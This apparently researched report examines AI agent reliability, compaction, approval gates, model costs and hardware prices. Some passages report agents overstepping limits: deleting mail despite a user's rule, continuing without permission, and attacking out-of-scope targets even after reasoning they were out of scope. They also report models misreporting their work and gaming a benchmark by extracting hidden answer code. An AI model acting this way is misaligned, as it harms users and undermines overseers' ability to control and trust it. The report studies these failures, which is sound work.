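With an approval gate, the harness enforces the rule itself. When the model calls the restricted deletion tool, the harness pauses and shows the request to the user. It carries out the deletion only if the user approves, and otherwise reports the user's refusal to the model. This takes no extra model calls, and compaction can't remove the rule because the rule isn't in the context.

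In Wang and colleagues' mailbox experiment, a gate on the delete tool would have prevented the deletions in all 30 sessions. It would also have worked in the 13 sessions where the agent deleted mail even though the user had just repeated the rule.

Anthropic says in its guide to memory in Claude Code that written instructions come with "no guarantee of strict compliance". It recommends using permission settings or hooks to block an action regardless of what the model decides. Hooks are commands that the harness runs at fixed points, such as before a tool call. VelvetShark's *OpenClaw Memory Masterclass*, by an OpenClaw maintainer, gives similar advice. Neither guide measures how many accidents these controls prevent.

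A gate covers only actions that a program can recognise. If the harness gates the delete tool but also lets the agent run commands, the agent can delete mail with a command, and it might be able to move messages to the trash with the ordinary move tool. A simple check on tool names can't enforce a rule such as "don't send anything that might upset a client".

Keeping the instructions mainly takes up the user's time. If the agent has 2,000 emails to delete and each approval takes five seconds, the user spends almost three hours approving deletions. Approving 50 at a time reduces this to 40 decisions, but the user may then approve a batch without reading it. The provider's cache can also expire during long waits for approval.

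### What deployed agents do

Claude Code reads standing instructions from a text file called CLAUDE.md. After each compaction, it rereads the file in the project's main folder and puts it back into the context, which is a form of pinning. According to Anthropic's guides and *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025), other instructions are less likely to survive compaction.

| Where the instruction is | What happens after compaction |
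|---|---|
| System prompt | Still applies |
| CLAUDE.md in the main folder | Claude Code reloads it from disk |
| Notes that Claude saves for itself | Claude Code reloads them from disk |
| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder, or a rule tied to certain files | Missing in its original form until the agent next works with a matching file |
| A skill, meaning instructions loaded for a particular kind of task | Claude Code reloads it, but shortens long skills and may drop the oldest |
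| The conversation only | Survives only if the summary includes it |

A user who types a rule into the chat has to make sure it is also saved to a file. The user can ask Claude to remember the rule, which saves it to Claude's own notes, or to add it to CLAUDE.md. A larger context window doesn't remove this need because, according to Anthropic, compaction works the same way with a million tokens.

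Anthropic also advises keeping each CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines, because Claude follows longer files less reliably. If two instructions conflict, Claude may follow either one. Claude Code has a command that looks for outdated or conflicting instructions, but the user has to run it and approve the changes.

OpenClaw also reloads certain files, so VelvetShark advises users to put lasting rules in those files rather than in the chat. Shortly before compaction, OpenClaw gives the agent an extra turn to save important information to disk, according to codepointer, in *[OpenClaw] 8 Ways to Stop Agents from Losing Context*. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, an extra turn with 900,000 cached tokens and a 500-token note would cost about 20 cents. But the agent chooses what to save, so it may leave out a rule, just as a summary can.

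Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* recommends using a cheaper model for summaries in its agent software. This saves money because the summary call comes when the context is largest, which usually makes it the most expensive call in a session. But the choice of model strongly affects which rules are kept in the summary, so a developer who follows this advice should pin the rules first.

### 15 megabytes or 285 gigabytes

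A user who wants to protect a rule from compaction could also pay for a larger window. At Llama 3.1 70B's 327,680 bytes per token, the cache for a pinned policy takes

47 × 327,680 bytes ≈ 15 MB

Extending the window from 131,072 tokens to one million takes, once the window is full,

868,928 × 327,680 bytes ≈ 285 GB

The larger window needs about 18,500 times as much memory. The table adds two more realistic sets of rules. One is the size Anthropic uses as an example for a user's personal instructions, and the other assumes ten words per line.

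| Text in the context | Tokens | KV cache |
|---|---|---|
| A policy in Chen's test | 47 | 15 MB |
| Example file of personal instructions | 320 | 105 MB |
| Rule file of 200 lines | about 2,900 | 950 MB |
| Extension to one million tokens | 868,928 | 285 GB |

The difference in price is smaller but still very large. In the 200-call session on Claude Fable 5.2, pinning 47 tokens would add less than half a cent, while avoiding compaction altogether would add about $8.

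The comparison leaves out an important benefit of the larger window, which also keeps the exact text of hundreds of thousands of tokens of email. A user who needs those details still needs the larger window or has to have the agent look them up again.

It also leaves out the memory needed to find the rule. The weights of a 9-billion-parameter extractor take about 18 GB at two bytes per parameter, over a thousand times the size of the pinned policy's cache. One copy can serve many users, so each user's share is small. A user who writes the rule in the right file doesn't need the extractor.

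Both figures are smaller for a newer model that needs less cache per token, but their ratio stays at 18,500 if the reduction is the same for every token.

The memory comparison also doesn't show how well the agent obeys. Wang and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b with the rule at the beginning of a full 100,000-token history, and it complied 59% to 71% of the time, depending on the kind of history. When the same rule came directly after a summary, compliance averaged 94% to 98%. For this model, compacting the history and restating the rule led to higher compliance than keeping the full history. Compliance may fall less over long histories in stronger models, but the mailbox would not fit even in a million-token window, so the harness would still have to preserve the rule at each compaction.

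## How much reliability do stronger models and repeated attempts buy?

Pinning keeps a rule in the context, but the agent still has to sort each email correctly and act on the rule. A user who wants fewer mistakes can switch to a stronger model, let the model reason for longer, or run the same step several times and compare the results. All of these take more computation, and they prevent different errors.

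### What a stronger model costs

A server has to hold all of a model's weights in memory:

bytes for the weights = parameters × bytes per parameter

Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights. Mistral Large 4, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026, has 1.05 trillion of them. At two bytes each, they take up 2.1 TB, which requires 27 H100 chips to store, compared with two for Llama 3.1 70B. Storing each parameter in one byte reduces this to 14 chips but may make the model less accurate.

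The computation depends on a different number:

operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. Mistral Large 4 has many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and selects a few of them for each token. Only 49 billion parameters are active at a time, so a token takes about 98 billion operations. Llama 3.1 70B uses all its weights for every token and needs 140 billion. The newer model needs 30% less arithmetic per token but 15 times as much memory for its weights, because the unused experts have to stay in memory in case the next token needs them.

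The memory Mistral's models need has grown faster than the computation they do per token. The previous version, Mistral Large 3, has 675 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active (Mistral, 2025). In the next version, the total grew by 56% and the number of active parameters by 20%.

Reasoning adds to the cost because the model produces more tokens. If it writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 500-token answer, it produces 21 times as many tokens as it would for the answer alone. On Claude Fable 5.2, this raises the price of the output from 2 cents to 42 cents.

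The price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a finished task. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The new model's prices are 20% lower for ordinary input and output and 60% lower for cached input. These cuts are too small to explain the whole saving, so it must also have used fewer tokens.

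### How errors compound

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and any error ruins the result. Then

chance of completing the task = pⁿ

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so 90% of the time. This improvement of 0.9 percentage points per step reduces the share of failed tasks from 63% to 10%.

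The formula underestimates the reliability of agents that notice their own mistakes. If the agent corrected half its errors, the 37% would rise to 61%. But an agent can't correct every error it notices. It can move a misfiled email to the right folder, but it may not be able to recover a permanently deleted one.

### Voting on each step

A harness can also call the model three times with the same input and carry out the action that at least two of the outputs agree on. If the attempts are independent, the majority is right with probability

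p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

This raises 99% to 99.97% per step, and the chance of completing 100 steps to 97%, for about three times the computation.

Three calls to the same model are unlikely to be fully independent, though, because they use the same weights and the same input. If an invoice looks like an advertisement, all three may mistake it for one. If all the attempts make the same error on 0.2% of steps, no number of votes can raise the chance of completing 100 steps correctly above 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%.

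| Method | Success per step | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 99% | 37% |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 99.97% | 97% |
| Majority of three, shared error on 0.2% of steps | 99.78% | 80% |
| Any number of votes, same shared error | at most 99.8% | at most 82% |
| Stronger model, one attempt | 99.9% | 90% |

Voting on each step corrects errors before they accumulate, but voting on complete runs can make the result worse when most runs fail. If the agent ran the whole 100-step task three times, with a 37% chance of success each time, at least two runs would be correct only 30% of the time.

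### One success or five

People often measure success over repeated attempts with pass@k or pass^k. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance that all k succeed (pass^k) is pᵏ. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, pass@5 is 99.97% and pass^5 is 33%.

Pass@k is useful when there is a way to tell which attempt succeeded. A programmer with good automated tests can let an agent try five times and keep the version that passes. Nobody has such a test for "sensible folders", and pass^k is the relevant measure for a user who gives the agent new mail every morning and needs it to succeed every time.

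The 99.97% figure also holds only if every task has the same 80% chance of success. In practice, agents solve some tasks every time and never solve others. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

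If the mixed tasks succeed half the time, the agent completes 50% of all tasks on the first attempt. With five attempts and a perfect way of choosing among them, it completes 66%. If every task had an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt, five attempts would give 97%. Retries don't help with the third of tasks that the agent always fails, so those need a stronger model, a better tool or a person.

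### A million steps without an error

The most striking result for voting comes from *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), which presents a system called MAKER. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving disks between pegs under fixed rules. With 20 disks, the solution takes just over a million moves. A single agent would need an error rate of about one in ten million moves to have a 90% chance of finishing.

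MAKER gives each move to a separate model call. It keeps asking for answers to the same move until one answer is k votes ahead of any other, then goes on to the next move. If there are only two possible answers and the attempts are independent, the chance of choosing the right one is

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

At 99% accuracy per call, accepting each answer once it leads by three votes gives a 36% chance of completing a million moves without an error. Requiring a lead of four raises that to 99% and takes only about a third more calls. If each call were right 90% of the time, a lead of eight votes would still give a 98% chance, at about ten calls per move. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of calls grows only slightly faster than the length of the task.

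Each call also needs only the current position of the disks and the instructions for one move, so the system avoids the problems of long contexts and compaction.

However, the puzzle suits this method unusually well because the prompt already contains the strategy, every move has one correct answer, and two answers are easy to compare. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes MAKER's voting as random redundancy rather than a check that can prove an answer right or wrong. Such repetition removes random errors but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

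Much of an agent's work doesn't divide into such small pieces. People can't easily split METR's longest tasks, such as debugging a complex system where each repair reveals a new problem. Sorting mail is much closer to the puzzle, since each email needs one short decision that depends mainly on that email and the list of folders.

### Time horizons

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks an agent can complete. It times skilled people on software, machine-learning and security tasks, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates human time to the agent's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent's predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%. Both horizons are in human time, so they indicate how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs.

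In late 2025, METR put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists newer values from METR's October 2026 data file, which uses a larger set of tasks and a corrected calculation.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
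| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

The tasks these agents can complete with 80% reliability are only a quarter to a tenth as long as those they can complete with 50% reliability. A large gain in the 50% horizon doesn't always come with a large gain in the 80% horizon. Opus 4.6 has more than twice the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5, but its 80% horizon is only 21 minutes longer.

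These comparisons are rough. Revising the tasks and calculation hardly changed Opus 4.5's 50% horizon but raised its 80% horizon from 27 to 49 minutes. METR (2026) explains in a note on the method's limits that the two horizons aren't independent estimates. Both come from one simple curve, so better results on long tasks can lower the 80% horizon.

The curve may also have the wrong shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore takes much less progress than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. In this range, a small change in an agent's results can change its horizon a lot, which may be one reason the 27-minute figure changed so much.

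Even an 80% success rate is low for unattended work. Extending METR's curve for Mythos Preview to 99% would give a horizon of three to four minutes. This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because it falls in the range where Fithian found the curve nearly flat. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

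The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual values. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the assumptions about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time, which METR estimates at about four months, changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis included people's failed attempts.

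METR has had more trouble measuring the newest models. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Metavert gives a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success, and METR considers neither figure robust. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

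Success rates are lower in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

These are large gains in seven months, but they suggest a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, far below the best benchmark results. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success has grown much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than real work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on the organisation's own tasks,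 and none met its standard for employees.

### Are stronger models more consistent?

A time horizon averages over many tasks, so it is a poor guide to whether an agent will repeat its success on the same one. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University tested this consistency in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They ran 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 on 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web searches and files, and 26 τ-bench tasks, in which the agent handles requests from airline customers. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the requests, introduced technical faults and asked the agents how confident they were.

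Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose considerably but the overall reliability score rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. All the models often failed tasks they had already completed once, and many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. Technical faults affected their performance much less.

The overall score doesn't quite measure what most users mean by reliability. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues calculate the consistency of the outcome as

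(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds in four out of five attempts scores 0.36. One that always succeeds scores 1, but so does one that always fails. The outcome also makes up only a ninth of the overall score. The rest depends on whether the agent takes similar steps each time, uses similar amounts of computation, copes with changes and judges its own success well. Someone who only wants the mail in the right folders may not care if the agent takes a different route each day.

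Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways and so vary more between runs. The consistency formula may also contribute, since it gives a small model a higher score for failing the same hard tasks every time. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

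When an agent produces several different answers, its stated confidence in each is a weak basis for choosing among them. Recent models' average confidence matches their average success rate more closely than earlier models' did. But on the GAIA benchmark, confidence became no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and in some of the newest models it was worse.

Rabanser and colleagues used only one harness for each set of tasks, and their newest models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A later result for GPT-6.2 Astra shows that the problem remains. OpenAI said, according to IBTimes UK, that the model answered 62.5% of questions about spreadsheets and reports correctly in all five attempts. Its average accuracy on a single attempt could have been as high as 92.5%, if it missed each of the other questions only once.

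### Reliability per dollar

None of these studies directly compares what the same level of reliability costs across model sizes. The available figures suggest that the largest model is often poor value for routine work. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Sol, its cheaper model for everyday tasks, came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on a coding test at about a fifth of the cost. However, the test measures accuracy rather than consistency, and OpenAI sells both models.

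Reading the whole mailbox three times with Haiku 5.5, in short batches, would cost about $3, while reading it once with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $80. If Haiku chose the right folder 97% of the time, one pass would misfile about 600 of the 20,000 emails. Taking the majority vote of three independent passes would reduce that to about 53. Fable would have to be right 99.7% of the time to match that in one pass.

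The real gain from voting would be smaller, because some emails are ambiguous and Haiku would probably misfile them in all three passes. Rewording the prompt for each pass might make the errors less alike. The harness could also send the stronger model only the emails on which the passes disagree. If those made up 9% of the mail, rereading them would cost about $7, for a total of $10. This approach would cost an eighth as much as using Fable for everything, but it would miss the emails that Haiku misfiles the same way every time.

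A stronger model is better value for tasks that a weaker one can't do at all. OpenAI's researchers seem to agree. In October, the median researcher there used agents that would cost $2,400 a day at list prices, even though those agents failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks when left alone.

### Does a more capable model obey better?

In Rabanser and colleagues' study, the most capable model from each company broke the fewest rules. The airline agent's rules included checking a customer's identity and not making unauthorised changes. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Agents often do this because they miscalculate, so more capable models should do it less.

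The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that, after internal safety tests, OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. But according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it sometimes carried on with a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

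*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said safety and alignment always involve "a trade-off". An agent that pushes past obstacles finishes more tasks, but it can treat a rule as an obstacle too. The rule "Ask before deleting anything" makes the mailbox agent stop repeatedly, so training that discourages stopping could make the agent less likely to follow it. OpenAI said it would investigate why GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped its limits, but it has not published how often this happened.

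Tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra support the same conclusion. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute placed OpenAI models in simulated security exercises. GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers outside the permitted targets in 29.2% of runs, versus 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests. In some runs, the model reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, for example because it considered the action harmless.

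The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. The percentages count only completed attacks. A weaker model might try just as often but fail, so part of the increase could reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness to break the rules, though the harm to the target's owner is the same either way.

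A more capable model therefore seems likely to break fewer rules by mistake, but it may break more of the rules that would stop it from finishing a task. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after news of the cancelled release. The results that IBTimes UK reports cover the quality and cost of the model's work, not whether it asks for permission more reliably.

Repeated attempts can even increase this risk. Suppose an agent deletes mail without permission in 2% of runs. If the user runs it five times to get the best set of folders, the chance of at least one unauthorised deletion rises to almost 10%. The harness can avoid this increase by calling the model three times before each deletion and taking a vote, but a model that works around permission requirements may well choose to delete in all three calls.

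## Is the hardware getting cheaper, and where do the savings go?

Cheaper computation would make longer contexts, stronger models and repeated attempts easier to afford. But the "price of AI" can mean the price of a gigabyte of memory, an hour on a chip, a token from a model of a given quality, or a finished task, and these prices have moved in different directions. Memory became several times more expensive in 2026. Tokens of a given quality became cheaper in 2025 but seem to have levelled off in the first half of 2026. Finished tasks have probably become much cheaper for users who keep switching to newer models. Chip rents are the least well documented of the four.

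### A gigabyte of memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is made of stacked DRAM chips, the ordinary working memory of computers. The research firm TrendForce tracks the contract prices that large buyers pay for DRAM. The first two figures in the table, from Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026), cover only ordinary DRAM. The others come from ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026).

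| Quarter | Rise in contract prices over the previous quarter |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 45–50% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 90–95% (forecast) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | about 80% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | about 40% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | about 20% (forecast) |

Together, these rises would make DRAM more than eight times as expensive as it was in the third quarter of 2025. The average price buyers paid probably rose less. According to UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*, industry DRAM revenue reached $192.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 4.7 times as much as a year earlier. The prices in the table rose about sevenfold over the same period, but the average price can't have risen more than revenue unless manufacturers shipped less memory. Long-term contracts, which now cap the price of almost half of all purchases, may explain part of the gap.

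DRAM prices are rising more slowly. In December, TrendForce expected a fourth-quarter rise of 10–15% for ordinary DRAM, or 15–20% with HBM included. But it has underestimated rises before. In October 2025 it predicted a rise of 18–23% for the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025), and the actual rise was about twice as large. In January 2026 it predicted 55–60% for the first quarter, according to Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026), and a month later it raised this to 90–95%.

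Ordinary DRAM and HBM share factory capacity, so a shortage of one spreads to the other. In mid-2025, HBM3e, then the leading type of HBM, cost more than four times as much as DDR5, the standard server memory. Manufacturers shifted production towards HBM, which left less capacity for DDR5. DDR5 then rose in price so fast that TrendForce expected it to become the more profitable product in early 2026, which would give manufacturers a reason to shift some capacity back. Agents increase demand for both. ITHome's report lists longer context windows and growing KV caches among the causes of the price rises.

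New plants from Samsung and Micron won't open before 2028. In March 2026, the chairman of SK Group, whose subsidiary SK Hynix makes more than half of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), said that the supply of silicon wafers was over 20% below demand. Securing more would take at least four to five years, he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*.

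SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, told Reuters in July that 2027 would be the worst year for memory supply in the industry's history (CNA, *SK Hynix CEO sees worst-ever memory supply shortage in 2027*, 2026). At a factory groundbreaking in Indiana on 27 August, he said he expected the shortage to last until the end of 2030 (Eastmoney, *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年*, 2026).

SK Hynix benefits when customers expect scarcity, so its customers' contracts are better evidence than its forecasts. By late October it had long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). But its shares had fallen by just over half since their mid-year peak, partly because investors feared that spending on AI would slow. If it does, the shortage could end earlier than SK Hynix forecasts.

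### An hour on a chip

Kiyawat and Skadron use an H100 rental price of $3.00 an hour, from a March 2025 newspaper report. That price is too old to show how the memory shortage has affected rents, and a single figure can't show a trend.

Each new generation of chips also does more work per hour. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists Nvidia's H100 with 80 GB of memory and a reading speed of 3.35 terabytes a second, and the newer B200 with 180 GB and 8 terabytes a second. Since memory speed limits decoding, the B200 should cost less per output token if its rent is less than about 2.4 times the H100's, or about $7 an hour if an H100 rents for $3.00.

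Context length matters even more. Eight H100s cost $24 an hour at that rent. In the earlier example with Llama 3.1 70B, they produced about 7,800 tokens a second for short conversations and 480 for full-length ones. A million output tokens would therefore cost about 85 cents in short conversations and $14 in full-length ones.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which counts memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. More capacity should lower hardware rents, but *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

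### A token of fixed quality

Researchers have to hold the model's quality constant to measure token prices fairly. One way is to track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given benchmark score. Epoch AI did this and found that the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a much slower decline across the whole market. Zhu collected 21,024 list prices and adjusted them for each model's capability, estimated from benchmark scores. The adjusted price fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The prices of models already on sale fell by only 7% a year. The rest of the decline came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price, so users get that part of the savings only if they switch models.

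The choice of models explains only part of the difference. When Zhu tracked only the cheapest of the more capable models, prices fell by 37% to 57% a year, far less than a ninefold fall. The studies also cover different periods, and prices may have fallen faster before 2025.

Zhu warns against using the series to forecast later prices. Half of the decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when the data first included several cheap new models. From January to July 2026, the index didn't fall. Some list prices have since risen. In August, according to the newsletter The Signal, DeepSeek introduced peak and off-peak rates for its V4-Pro model, tripling the price of input at peak times and more than quadrupling the price of output.

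The index also leaves out discounts for cached input. These discounts have grown quickly, but even a large cut in the cached price has a limited effect on the bill. In one coding example in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), cached input made up 90% to 94% of the tokens but only 27% to 38% of the cost, at the list prices of the Chinese model Kimi K3. Output made up less than 4% of the tokens but at least half the cost. If cached input were free, the agent would still cost 62% to 73% as much.

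*The Harness Effect* (2026) states instead that input accounts for nearly the whole bill, because agents can read about 100 tokens for every one they write. This is true without caching, but if output costs five times as much as ordinary input and cached input costs a tenth as much, output makes up about a third of the bill at the same ratio.

### A completed task

The cost of completing a task can fall even when token prices don't, because a better model may need fewer tokens. Epoch AI gives an example from FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell threefold rather than almost ninefold.

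Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. They attribute about a threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition. Over the same period, the cost of running the best models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Users therefore pay much less for last year's results, but more if they always want the best available.

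| Estimate | What stays fixed | Price after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, per token | Benchmark score, cheapest model | 1/9 to 1/900 |
| Zhu, per token | Capability, across models on sale | about 3/5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, per benchmark run | Benchmark score | 1/5 to 1/10 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Performance on tasks, cheapest method | 1/13 |

Epoch AI's newest estimate is that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls 13-fold each year. The estimate is based on the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget at each level. Few users search that thoroughly, so most will save less.

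Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task but couldn't tell whether it had risen or fallen. Zhu had only one count of each model's tokens per task, from summer 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. The first version of the paper reported that the price per task had stopped falling, but the November revision withdraws that claim. The data also include only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate, so they can't confirm or refute that estimate.

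Another way to judge the price is to compare it with human labour. Redwood Research estimated the length of tasks that agents could complete half the time if they had to cost less than a fixed fraction of what a person would, from 1/4 down to 1/32. Progress was about as fast with these caps as without them, which suggests that higher spending per task doesn't explain most of the progress.

Models also differ greatly in how many tokens they use for the same work. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash cost about 22 cents per million tokens and Hunyuan hy4 about 84 cents. But DeepSeek used ten times as many tokens, so it cost $10.07 per task, compared with $3.71 for Hunyuan.

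Including spending on failures, each solved task cost $19 with Hunyuan and $838 with GPT-6 Astra. This comparison is biased towards Hunyuan, because the figures imply that it solved about a fifth of the tasks while Astra solved almost half, and the additional tasks were presumably harder.

### The rebound effect

When something becomes cheaper to use, people tend to use more of it, which cancels part of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. If use grows faster than the price falls, total spending goes up. William Stanley Jevons observed this in 1865 with coal, as steam engines became more efficient.

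AI users can spend the savings on keeping longer histories, running more agents at once or having agents check their work. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested agents that analyse data. Having several agents work together multiplied the cost per task by 1.7 to 4.0, depending on the group of models, and compaction multiplied it by 1.2 to 1.8.

Running the mailbox agent three times on each email and taking a vote would triple its cost. Prices would have to fall by two thirds to offset that, which would take a little over two years at Zhu's estimated rate of decline and about five months at Epoch AI's.

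Tasks now use far more tokens than in 2023, when a typical model reply had 100 to 200. The models in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* made an average of 262 calls per task, at a cost of $48. Much of this growth comes from giving agents larger jobs, which would also cost more if people did them. This is a rebound effect, in which cheaper computation leads to more use, but the user gets more work for the money.

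Other extra tokens achieve very little. In that test, between 83% and 99% of each model's cost went to tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $664 per unsolved task and $101 per solved one. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that coding agents' token use varied widely between runs and that using more tokens didn't lead to higher success rates. Hard tasks use more tokens and fail more often, so this doesn't prove that extra computation is useless. But a harness that detected and stopped hopeless runs early could save much of this cost.

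The evidence on total spending is mixed. Fortune (2026) reported in June that token prices had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, yet spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. This is consistent with a rebound, although some of the growth must come from new customers. Anthropic's spending on computation is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI, but that figure includes training.

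More recent figures suggest that the rebound has limits. In September, Fortune (2026) reported data from Ramp, which manages companies' spending, that showed American businesses paying 68 cents per million tokens, down 41% from $1.15 in March. At that price, they would have had to use about 70% more tokens to spend as much as they did in March. But the top 1% of customers, who provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business revenue, cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August. Businesses also moved to cheaper models, so the 41% drop doesn't measure how much prices fell for models of the same quality.

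### Hardware for long contexts

Kiyawat and Skadron propose a server built around memory instead of processors. The simplest version is a large pool of ordinary DRAM that many AI chips can read through CXL, a standard connection for sharing memory. Suppose agents on ten machines use the same 100,000-token handbook. With Llama 3.1 70B, each machine would normally store its own 33 GB cache of the handbook, but a shared pool would need to hold only one. More ambitious versions put processors in or beside the memory to compute attention or even run the whole model.

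In the most ambitious version, 23 memory modules that can do their own calculations would replace 19 H100s running DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. The paper estimates that the memory server would cost $27,664, compared with $570,000 for the H100s, and that the cost per million tokens would fall from $24.24 to $0.61.

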